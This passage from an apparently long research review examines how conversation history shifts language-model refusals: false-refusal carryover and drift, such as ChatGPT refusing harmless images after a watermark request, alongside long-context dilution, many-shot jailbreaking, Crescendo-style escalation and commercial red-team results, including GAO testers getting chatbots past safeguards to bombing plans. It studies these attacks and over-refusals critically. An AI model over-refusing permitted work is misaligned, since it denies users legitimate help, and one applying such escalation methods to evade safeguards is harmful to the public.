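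*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) reports a much larger effect in ChatGPT. On 14 November 2025, when the product identified its model as GPT-5.1, DeVilling ran 40 conversations by hand through the web interface. Thirty began with a request to remove the text from a watermarked property photograph, followed by a request for a clean recreation of the room. ChatGPT refused both. DeVilling then asked for four unrelated images (a kitchen, a bedroom, a geometric pattern and a coffee cup) and a short program to calculate mortgage payments. The other ten conversations contained only those last five requests.

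ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 unrelated image requests that followed the watermark request, and none of the 40 in the control conversations. It refused all 30 requests to draw the coffee cup, but it wrote the program in all 40 conversations.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. However, besides having no refusal, the control conversations had no uploaded photograph, no request to remove a watermark and no earlier turns of any kind. Uploading the same photograph and asking a harmless question about it would have been a better control, since it would show whether the image alone affected the next answer.

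The experiment also can't show whether the model or an outside filter blocked the images. DeVilling considers two explanations. The product may flag a conversation after a copyright violation and block every later image, or a filter may receive the whole history and wrongly treat the coffee cup as part of the earlier request. ChatGPT still produced four images, which is evidence against a block on every later image. The successful text requests suggest that the cause was specific to image generation. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT wrote that earlier requests had caused the problem, but a model can write a plausible explanation without access to the filter's decision.

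DeVilling also reports that the effect did not fade over about ten minutes, but the figures behind this claim are unreliable. The refusal counts for the three time periods (39, 51 and 27) add up to 117 instead of 116. The periods also cover all 120 requests, although DeVilling notes that the first 20 conversations lack systematic timing data. One person ran all the conversations on one interface and classified the replies. The result shows that an entire function can stop working after a refused request, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other products or in ChatGPT today.

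### Protection against later attacks

Carryover from an earlier refusal is useful when the later requests are harmful. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, had one language model try to draw unsafe replies from six others in seven languages. The attacking model succeeded within five exchanges in 54.7% of all conversations. The first reply was a refusal in 29% of conversations, and it succeeded in only 6.6% of those.

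A conversation counts as a success if any reply is unsafe, including the first, so comparing those two figures directly is misleading. In 30.5% of the conversations, the first reply was already unsafe, and a plain refusal can't be unsafe. The rest began with a safe reply that was not a refusal. The reported averages imply that roughly 55% of these later produced an unsafe reply, about eight times the rate after a refusal.

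Even the corrected gap doesn't measure the effect of the refusal itself, because the first refusals weren't assigned at random. Singhania and colleagues argue that a refusal makes later attempts harder because it stays in the conversation. But models are more likely to refuse a blunt opening request, and they may refuse later requests on the same subject for the same reason. The models refused 49% of the opening requests taken from a public benchmark of direct questions, compared with 12% of those that people had written for the study.

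In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) inserted one or two exchanges before the user's message, each a harmful request followed by a refusal. Vicuna, a small open model, wrote the refusals, so the other models received refusals that were not their own. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded without inserted refusals and with two. One attack adds a computed string to the harmful request, and the other uses a language model to keep rewording it.

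| Model | Added string, no refusals | Added string, two refusals | Rewording, no refusals | Rewording, two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 60% | 4% | 59% | 48% |
| Llama 2 | 21% | 0% | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen | 35% | 21% | 43% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

This is causal evidence that refusals in the conversation history can protect a model, since Wei and colleagues chose when to insert them. The benefit varied widely, and Vicuna gained little against rewording. Protection was also weaker when the attack could adapt to the inserted text, with two refusals reducing the average success of the added string on the three open models from 65% to 40%. All four models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

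Wei and colleagues explain the effect with a simple mathematical model. They treat a language model as a mixture of a harmful component, with weight λ, and a safe component, with weight 1 − λ. Each inserted refusal is at least e^Δ times as likely to come from the safe component, where Δ is a positive number. By the same rule for updating odds that applies to a user's remarks, k refusals leave

odds of the harmful component ≤ [λ / (1 − λ)] × e^(−kΔ).

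If the harmful component starts with a weight of 10%, its odds are 1 to 9. Two refusals, each five times as likely under the safe component, reduce the odds to 1 to 225, or a probability of about 0.4%. A few examples could therefore have a large effect, but this calculation depends on the assumption that neither component changes its behaviour in response to the history. Vicuna's small improvement against rewording suggests that the real process is less simple. The derivation also covers only harmful requests, so it can't be used to estimate how many harmless ones the model would start refusing.

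The experiments also don't show whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous more often. Wei and colleagues found little change in scores on general language tasks, but those tasks don't include such requests. A model could score the same on them and still refuse many more of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

The rate of false refusals depends partly on how the refusals in the examples are worded. In later work, Kim and Kim found that examples containing a stock refusal sentence cause more false refusals than examples that give only the reason, which matches their fine-tuning results.

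*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several types of defence on safe prompts, counting both partial and full refusals. Defences that place examples in the conversation, as inserted refusals do, usually balanced safety and usefulness better than rule-based checks or highly cautious self-review. The rate of false refusals still depended heavily on the combination of model and defence, and it was consistently higher on XSTest than on ordinary conversational prompts. A developer using inserted refusals therefore has to test them on the particular model, with both attacks and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

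## What harmless earlier text does: topic, drift and length

Conversation history can change a model's next answer even when it contains no refusal and nobody is trying to manipulate the model. In Jordan's experiment, one harmless factual question beforehand made all nine models answer less often. Most real conversations are much longer, and many harmless ones deal with alarming subjects.

### Sensitive subjects in a harmless setting

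*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MS-XSB, a benchmark that tests how models handle conversations with many disturbing but harmless prompts. It has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. In one, a student preparing for an ethics course asks whether it is right to kill one person to save five. In another, someone learning German wants alarming sentences translated. Every prompt is harmless within its scenario, but many would look dangerous on their own.

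The researchers gave the 600 prompts to four open models and classified the replies by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but its rate of full compliance fell from 70% over the first five turns to 56% over all twenty. Qwen2-VL, a small model that also accepts images, did worst, and its rate fell from just under 40% to 27%. Llama-3.3 and DeepSeek-Coder came in between.

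These figures understate the decline, because each one averages all the turns so far. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 70% over the first five turns and 56% over all twenty, so it must have averaged about 51% over the last fifteen. The same calculation gives roughly 23% for Qwen2-VL.

Yuan and colleagues blame accumulated deviation. A reply that departs from what the scenario calls for becomes context for the next one, and the departures build up. If a partial refusal at turn 7 makes another more likely at turn 8, this is a form of refusal carryover.

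However, the test procedure offers another explanation. The model received the scenario text only with the first prompt. From the second turn on, it received the current prompt and up to four of its own most recent replies, without the user's earlier messages. By turn 6, its reply to the first prompt was gone too. In the German scenario, the instruction to translate is part of the scenario text. Late in the conversation, the model therefore receives a bare question about something illegal, with only its last four replies to suggest that the user wants a translation. Refusing could then be correct, because the benchmark labels the prompt "safe" based on a history the model no longer has. The later prompts also differ from the earlier ones and may be harder.

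Yuan and colleagues also ran the prompts without context, which generally lowered full compliance. Over twenty turns, three of the models fully refused about as often as they did with context, or slightly less often. DeepSeek-Coder refused far more often, with some differences above 40 percentage points. The researchers suggest that this coding model answers more readily in a technical setting, which many of the scenarios provide. For that model at least, harmless history prevented many false refusals. The decline over twenty turns could partly reflect the loss of this benefit as the original scenario disappears. Resending the scenario with every prompt would show how much of the decline remains.

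### Drift in long conversations

The subject of a conversation also affects how closely a model keeps to its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this in three open models, using a direction in their internal activations that separates the default assistant persona from other roles. Other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default persona during coding and writing help, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though the simulated users were not attempting a jailbreak.

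Most of the drift came from the latest message rather than from a gradual build-up. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the direction, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Returning to a technical question would therefore probably bring the model most of the way back, though the earlier conversation also influences what a user says next.

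In a separate test, the researchers assigned the model a role, asked it an unrelated question and then sent a harmful request. Models gave more harmful answers when their first reply lay further from the default persona, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, corresponding to 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both lay about equally far from the default. Because this test used assigned roles, it doesn't measure how much an emotional but harmless conversation weakens refusal.

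*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) suggests that a very long conversation can have the opposite effect and make a model settle into refusing. The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and an unnamed commercial model. The model analysed other companies in detail, including the prospects of an AI recruitment start-up in South Korea, but when asked to judge its own provider, it repeatedly said it couldn't without internal documents. Lee calls this pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated events they can't control.

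We can't conclude from this conversation that its length caused the refusals, because the subject also changed between the market analyses Lee quotes (turns 14 to 16) and the refusals (turns 40 to 61). To separate the effects of length and subject, a researcher would have to ask the same question about the provider at turn 1 and at turn 80, in many conversations. Lee also selected sessions for having an early refusal followed by more refusals. The conversation was unusual too, because Lee deliberately pressed the model about contradictions in its answers.

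Lee adds a mathematical description in which the tendency to refuse is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C))).

Here A is the pressure from the model's safety and policy training, C is the model's competence at the task, and β sets how sharply refusals respond to the gap between A and C. Lee infers A and C from the conversation and the model's replies, so a refusal counts as evidence of the same pressure that is supposed to explain it. The formula therefore adds no independent evidence.

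Lee's study shows that one model, in one conversation, declined to assess its provider while doing similar work on other companies. Lee makes no causal or general claim, and the refusals concern the provider's interests more than danger. The study is a reason to run the controlled test, but it doesn't estimate how often long conversations produce such refusals.

### Filler text in agent tasks

To isolate the effect of length, researchers can add text unrelated to the request. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) did this with AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model carries out multi-step tasks with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. The study used the easiest version of the tasks, which gives detailed instructions and names the first tool to call, so that planning ability would matter as little as possible. This version has at most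 44 different harmful tasks, along with benign ones.

The filler ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and came in four kinds: random tokens, fiction, reference text on the same subject as the task, and descriptions of other tasks. It appeared either before or after the task. The table shows the main results, which are for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on benign tasks |
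|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate is given as a range because the paper's abstract and results section disagree. The abstract puts the rate at about 10% with 200,000 tokens of filler, while the results section describes it as half the starting rate, which would be about 40%. Refusals fell substantially on either figure, but the drop to 10% is not settled.

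Refusal rates are hard to interpret here without the task scores. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks, but its performance on both harmful and benign tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and it could no longer complete the harmful ones. Without the scores, its lower refusal rate would look like a sharp rise in harmful compliance.

GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate instead rose from about 5% to 40%, but this explains only part of the drop in its score on harmful tasks. If it had still done as well on the tasks it attempted, its average score would have dropped by a little over a third. Hadeliya and colleagues report a threefold drop, which implies that its score per attempted task roughly halved. This is only an estimate, since a model can earn partial credit before refusing, but it matches the halving on benign tasks. At 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused less than at 200,000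 but performed even worse.

Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that safety training caused the additional refusals. A model faced with a task and 200,000 random tokens might reply that it can't make sense of the input, and a judge could count that as a refusal. Outside filters run by the companies that provided access to the models may also have caused refusals, and the researchers couldn't distinguish these from the models' own.

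The setup also differs from a conversation because the filler in the main results follows the task, whereas conversation history precedes the current request. With random tokens placed before the task, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost performance more slowly. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks also varied with the kind of filler. It was highest with fiction, followed by reference text, random tokens and finally other tasks. A long history of ordinary prose may therefore reduce performance less than the main results suggest, but both comparisons measured task scores, so they don't show whether refusals would also change less.

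### Length in newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated the padding study on newer models. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed other things as well as length.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested whether models could answer questions about a fictional encyclopaedia as it grew from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some questions asked the model to confirm a false detail, such as the wrong diameter for a star, and the right response was to correct it. Models declined to answer a sharply higher share of these questions as the encyclopaedia grew, although nothing in the text or the questions was dangerous.

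| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | not tested |

Safety training is unlikely to have caused these replies, because the questions were about harmless subjects such as the width of an imaginary star. Many of the replies were probably admissions that the model couldn't find the answer. At 512,000 tokens, three in four of Sonnet 5's failures to recall a fact from one version of the text were statements that it had insufficient information. But a reduced ability to find facts doesn't explain all the replies. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku 4.5 still correctly answered 82% to 87% of questions that asked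 directly for a fact in three of the four text formats that Eliav tried, yet it declined nearly 90% of questions that stated a fact wrongly.

For plainly harmful requests, length alone seems to have a modest effect on most recent models. In the test by Fu and colleagues, safe replies to requests that stated a harmful aim dropped slightly, and most of that drop had occurred by 16,000 tokens, where the average was 96%. Gemini 3 Flash, the main exception, had fallen to 72% at that length. Because this measure counts incomplete answers as safe, a model that had lost track of the conversation would still score well.

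Text can also accumulate after a harmful request, when a model calls tools before replying. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 multimodal models harmful requests paired with images, once without tools and once with four tools, including one for zooming in and one for reading text in the picture. With tools, the average rate of harmful compliance rose from 22.1% to 26.3% for the proprietary models and from 40.7% to 47.7% for the open ones. The rate rose for every model, for example from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

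Takehi and colleagues propose that the tool outputs dilute the request, so that the model attends less to what made it harmful. When a model was given tools for requests it had refused without them, it almost never complied if it made no tool calls, and it complied more often the more calls it made. This is weak evidence for dilution, because a model that is going to refuse is unlikely to call a tool first. The decision to refuse or comply may therefore affect the number of calls, instead of the other way around.

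Two interventions are more informative. In the first, the researchers gave models only the zoom tool and compared it with a fake version that returned the original image. Average compliance was almost identical, at 34.0% and 34.2%, so new information from the tool can't be the main cause. In the second, they repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, which lowered compliance by an average of 7.6%. This fits the dilution account, but repeating a harmful request might also make a model more cautious in a short conversation.

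More turns don't always mean fewer refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of AgentHarm on eight models. Four refused more often in the multi-turn version and four less often, with an average difference of 6.3 percentage points. The versions also used different prompts and tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding turns, but it shows no general trend.

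### Threshold, discrimination or neither

Most of these experiments measured only one of the two errors, so they can't show whether the threshold moved or the model became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The multi-turn conversations in MS-XSB contain only harmless prompts, so they measure only how often the model refuses harmless requests (F). Takehi and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so they measured only how often it refuses those (H).

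The clearest evidence that length makes unsafe text harder to tell from safe text comes from outside filters. *LongGuard* (2026) tested how well filters detect unsafe content as a text grows from 250 to 32,000 tokens. Across 15 sets of results, the share of unsafe texts they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The share of safe texts they correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points, and part of that drop occurred because some filters stopped producing readable verdicts.

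In one test, the researchers lengthened the text with harmless material, and the detection rate fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When they reached the same length by repeating the unsafe passage instead, the rate fell by only about 18 points. Roughly two-thirds of the first drop therefore came from dilution and the rest from length itself.

If a filter's false alarm rate stays constant, any fall in z(H) lowers discrimination (d') by the same amount and raises the threshold (c) by half as much. Here z(H) drops from 0.71 to −0.67, so d' falls by about 1.4 and c rises by about 0.7, whatever the false alarm rate is. A stricter cut-off would catch more unsafe texts but also block more safe ones. A product that relies on such a filter could therefore become less safe in a long conversation even if the model's own refusals didn't change.

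The padding study fits this framework less neatly. A lower threshold alone could explain GPT-4.1-nano's rise in refusals from 5% to 40% only if refusals of benign tasks had risen by the same distance on the score line. A benign refusal rate of 1%, for example, would have had to reach about 18%. Hadeliya and colleagues plotted benign refusals but gave no figures for them in the text. Even a match wouldn't prove that only the threshold had changed, because the formulas apply only if every refusal is a judgement about danger.

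Suppose a model gives up on a fraction g of all requests because it can't handle the length, and judges the rest exactly as before. The measured rates then become

H′ = g + (1 − g)H and F′ = g + (1 − g)F.

If the model originally refused 95% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones, and g is 40%, the measured refusal rates are 97% and 43%. The formulas then give a d' of 2.06 instead of 3.29 and a c of −0.85 instead of 0. A researcher would conclude that the model had become both stricter and worse at recognizing danger, although its judgement of danger had not changed.

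Questions like Eliav's help expose this error because a model has no safety reason to refuse them. If it refuses them nearly as often as requests that sound dangerous, its refusals in a long conversation probably have little to do with danger. Grok 4 Fast poses the reverse problem, since its fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean a higher threshold. A model that has lost track of the task can't recognize that the task is harmful or carry it out.

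## How gradual escalation lowers refusal

*Escalation* is a series of requests, each slightly more sensitive than the last. A model may answer the whole series, including a final request that it would have refused if it had come first. If a user plans the conversation to get that final answer, it is a *multi-turn jailbreak*. But users who are just curious often escalate too, because people tend to ask general questions before specific ones.

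### Why a run of answers matters

A language model continues the patterns in its input, so a history of answered requests makes another answer more likely. The mathematical model that Wei and colleagues applied to inserted refusals also describes this opposite effect. Suppose the harmful component starts with a weight of 0.1%, and each answered harmful request is five times as likely under that component as under the safe one. Four such exchanges multiply the harmful component's odds by 625 and raise its weight to about 38%.

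The final request can also look milder than it would in a new conversation, because it may refer to the model's last reply without naming the dangerous subject. No single message then contains the whole aim. Fu and colleagues found that models often miss a harmful aim when they have to piece it together from different parts of a text.

By the Bayesian standard, an hour of ordinary chemistry questions should hardly change whether a model answers a sensitive one. Students and hobbyists can easily produce that history, but so can someone planning a jailbreak, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. Some fall in refusals might still be justified, because most people who ask a sensitive question after an hour of ordinary ones are presumably students or hobbyists.

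### Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) showed that gradual escalation makes models less likely to refuse. Its method, Crescendo, starts with a harmless-looking question and builds on the model's own replies. It had high success rates on all the chatbots tested, including ChatGPT, Gemini and models from Anthropic and Meta.

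In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues isolated the effect of the answered requests by filling a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then adding a real harmful request at the end. The invented requests are as harmful as the real one, so nothing escalates. On Claude 2.0, five exchanges had no effect, while 256 worked consistently.

Between those extremes, the effect followed a power law:

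−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K.

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, and E is an average over many requests. The left side is 0 when the harmful reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. C sets its starting level, α sets how quickly it falls as examples accumulate, and K is the level it approaches with unlimited examples. If K is 0, plotting both axes on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with steepness α.

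The table shows a hypothetical case with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, where quadrupling the number of examples halves the surprise.

| Examples | Surprise | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

This rise is much slower than in the mixture calculation, where four more examples would take the harmful component from 38% to 99.7% because each example counts in full. A real model apparently gives less weight to the hundredth example of the same behaviour than to the first few.

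The examples didn't have to match the final request. When the final request involved deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as matching ones. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. Anil and colleagues also found power laws for harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions after seeing worked examples. They suggest that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same ability to learn from the prompt, which would make the vulnerability hard to remove without damaging that ability.

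Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) found that ordinary safety training made a harmful reply less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but did not change α, the exponent that sets how quickly more examples raise that likelihood. Enough examples could therefore still overcome the training. Training against the attack only increased the number of examples needed. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

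Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had more success with training. They replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, some of which showed it recovering from such an attack. This flattened the slope and often eliminated it. However, they tested at most 48 examples because the model's context window was 8,192 tokens, and a delayed effect might have appeared with more examples. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026) reports that a new defence substantially reduced the attack's effectiveness on both open models and models available only through an API, so the attack still worked without it.

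Users of an ordinary chat product can't write the model's earlier replies themselves. They have to get the model to produce them, and gradual escalation is a way to do that.

### Several turns are also several tries

A user who escalates over ten turns gets up to ten chances to draw an unsafe reply. Work from 2025 argued that multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem, because they may succeed through extra chances rather than the conversation history. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that separates the components of these attacks, also warns that one method may outperform another through "simply a larger search budget". A fair test of escalation would compare it with the same number of requests, each made in a new conversation.

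If each cold request has a probability p of drawing an unsafe reply, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 5%, ten tries succeed 40% of the time.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated escalation succeeded in 54.2% of attacks on a model with circuit breakers, a form of safety training that interrupts harmful output from inside the model. Earlier work had found an average success rate of 3.8% for a variety of single-turn attacks. The gap suggests that escalation can matter a great deal, but it may also reflect extra attempts, because each escalation could run for ten turns and back up ten times to try something else. Twenty independent tries with a 3.8% success rate would have a 54% chance of producing at least one success.

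The match is this close partly by luck, because the two rates come from different tests and many turns in an escalation don't ask for anything harmful. Still, a gap between 3.8% and 54.2% could arise without any effect from earlier turns.

Repeated attempts can be very effective even when each one starts a new conversation. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026), an attacking model tried to make another model state a false fact about each of 50 subjects. The target had no record of earlier attempts. By the eighth attempt, the attacker had succeeded on 96% of the subjects, which corresponds to a success rate of about one in three per attempt. However, models may resist stating false facts less firmly than they refuse dangerous requests.

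Extra tries help mainly when the user changes the wording, as an adaptive attacker does. Resending the same words achieves less. When Jordan repeated refused prompts four times, every model still refused most of them, although that test left out the clearly harmful prompts. The formula overestimates the benefit of this kind of repetition. For example, if a 5% success rate means that the model always answers 5% of requests and never answers the rest, further tries add nothing.

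Neither single-turn nor multi-turn search is consistently better in direct comparisons. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compared them on three tasks and five models, and the better method depended on the task and the model. The multi-turn search always found additional failures in later turns, so it was useful for testing even where its overall success rate was no higher.

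### Persistence over 51 replies

Longer conversations give a model more chances to produce an unsafe reply. A study can partly avoid this problem by reporting the share of replies that are unsafe at each turn. If every reply had the same independent chance of being unsafe, that share would stay flat as the conversation continued.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured this share in three open models. One copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a fixed harmful goal instead of escalating towards it, and another copy replied. The study is therefore about persistence more than escalation. One opening prompt asked for medical advice that should come from a professional, and the other was about building weapons. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

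For the shorter conversations, the researchers generated two alternative messages at every turn and followed all 2,048 resulting paths, with ten random seeds. For the longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and prompt. They number messages from 0, so "depth 11" is the model's sixth reply and "depth 101" is its 51st.

| Model and prompt | Safe, first reply | Safe, sixth reply | Safe, 51st reply |
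|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Refusal began to decline at about the second reply, and most of the decline had happened by the sixth. A test that stopped after one reply would therefore have missed nearly all of it.

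The objection still partly applies to these figures, because one unsafe reply can lead to more. If each reply to the medical prompt had a 15% chance of turning unsafe, as Gemma's first reply did, and the conversation then stayed unsafe, 0.85^6, or 38%, of sixth replies would be safe. The researchers measured the same share. For GPT-OSS, the same calculation gives 53%, and they measured 46%. In both cases, repeated chances could explain the first unsafe reply without the model becoming more likely to give one as the conversation went on. The conversation history could then have kept later replies unsafe.

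That account fits the other four cases less well. They all began at 100%, though each of those figures comes from only 20 replies, two first replies per seed, so the true rates could be somewhat lower. But if the lapse rate were constant and high enough to explain the later declines, all four cases would have started with 20 safe replies out of 20 only about once in 5,600 times. So later messages were probably more effective than the opening one, either because of the accumulated history or because the simulated user found better wording.

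According to the classifier Salmani and Lewis used, the user's messages generally became safer over time, while the model's replies became less safe. Increasingly blunt requests therefore probably did not cause the decline. However, a user can still pursue a harmful goal with a message that looks harmless to a classifier by referring to earlier turns.

The study also used only two prompts, fairly small models and one automatic judge, whose verdicts may depend on the surrounding conversation. Salmani and Lewis present the result as proof that such a decline can occur and don't estimate how common it is.

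### Tests of commercial chatbots

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, a networking and security company. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts. They also ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives the attack success rates for seven of the models. The last column, which is not a Cisco result, gives the rate calculated by applying the formula for repeated tries to the single-turn rate, assuming that each attack offers five independent chances.

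| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Expected from five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 74.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 87.5% |

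For Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning, five tries would explain almost the whole increase. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro have higher rates than the estimate for five tries, but ten tries would be enough to explain them. The difference between the two rates therefore can't be used to measure the effect of conversation history. History may still have had an effect, because the formula gives an upper estimate, since some prompts probably never succeed.

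Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded much less often over several turns than in one, and two other Amazon models showed the same reversal. The most likely reason is that the two tests used different material. Many single-turn prompts already contained tricks such as impersonation or paraphrase, so they weren't plain requests. None of Cisco's main results compares the same request with and without earlier turns.

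Gradual escalation was the least successful of the five multi-turn strategies in the comparison. It worked in 20.04% of attacks, while role-play, the most successful, worked in 29.89%. Success rates varied far more by model than by strategy. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast.

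Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 11% and 25% of the time against each of the nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were among the more resistant systems of early 2026. Cisco chose many prompts because they were difficult, and tested the models without the filters that a finished product may have. These percentages shouldn't be applied to the newer models that have since replaced many of those in the study.

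According to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, researchers in a second Cisco test obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. This shows that a short escalation can succeed on leading products, but not how often. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, but this is probably not the rate for questions about biological weapons, because it matches Grok's rate across all subjects in the earlier study.

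In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), describes one scenario for each chatbot. Two chatbots produced information for a mass-casualty bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. Experts helped verify that the information was usable.

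GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but its investigators got around them with what the agency calls common techniques. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that every chatbot refused at first. One platform locked the investigators' account after it had already provided the information.

GAO has kept its methods secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether escalation, rewording or repetition overcame the refusals. The companies objected that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have provided the same material, and noted that they had strengthened their safeguards since May. The lack of a control group matters for judging how much harm the answers could do, but it doesn't change the finding that four major products refused and later complied, which is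 inconsistent whatever the cause.

### The same request, sent once

Sending the final request only once in every condition is the clearest way to remove the advantage of extra chances. Many-shot experiments do this, since the model writes only one reply. They show that answered requests in the history can increase harmful compliance even when the final request is not repeated, although the answers are invented and the histories can be very long.

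*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with a short conversation history. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to synthesize six regulated substances, with and without each of seven persuasion techniques. They ran each combination of model, substance and technique 500 times with the technique and 500 times without it, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

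Only one of the seven techniques in that experiment, commitment, used an earlier turn in the conversation. It first asked the model how to synthesize a related, less sensitive substance. After the model had answered, compliance with the target request was 83%, compared with 47% when the target request came first. The other six techniques, such as invoking an authority or a shared identity, changed only the wording of a request with no earlier turns, and they raised compliance by an average of about 12 percentage points.

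This 36-point increase, from 47% to 83%, was the largest among the seven techniques. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the techniques, because the size of each effect depends on how they wrote the prompts. The comparison between the two percentages doesn't rely on that ranking, though. Repeated attempts can't explain the increase, because each conversation included the target request only once.

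The control had no earlier turn, so the increase might come from having any previous exchange. Jordan's results make that unlikely, because a harmless exchange beforehand either lowered the rate of answering or made little difference. An earlier reply to a similar request may act as a precedent in a way that a reply to a harmless factual question does not. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used very different final requests.

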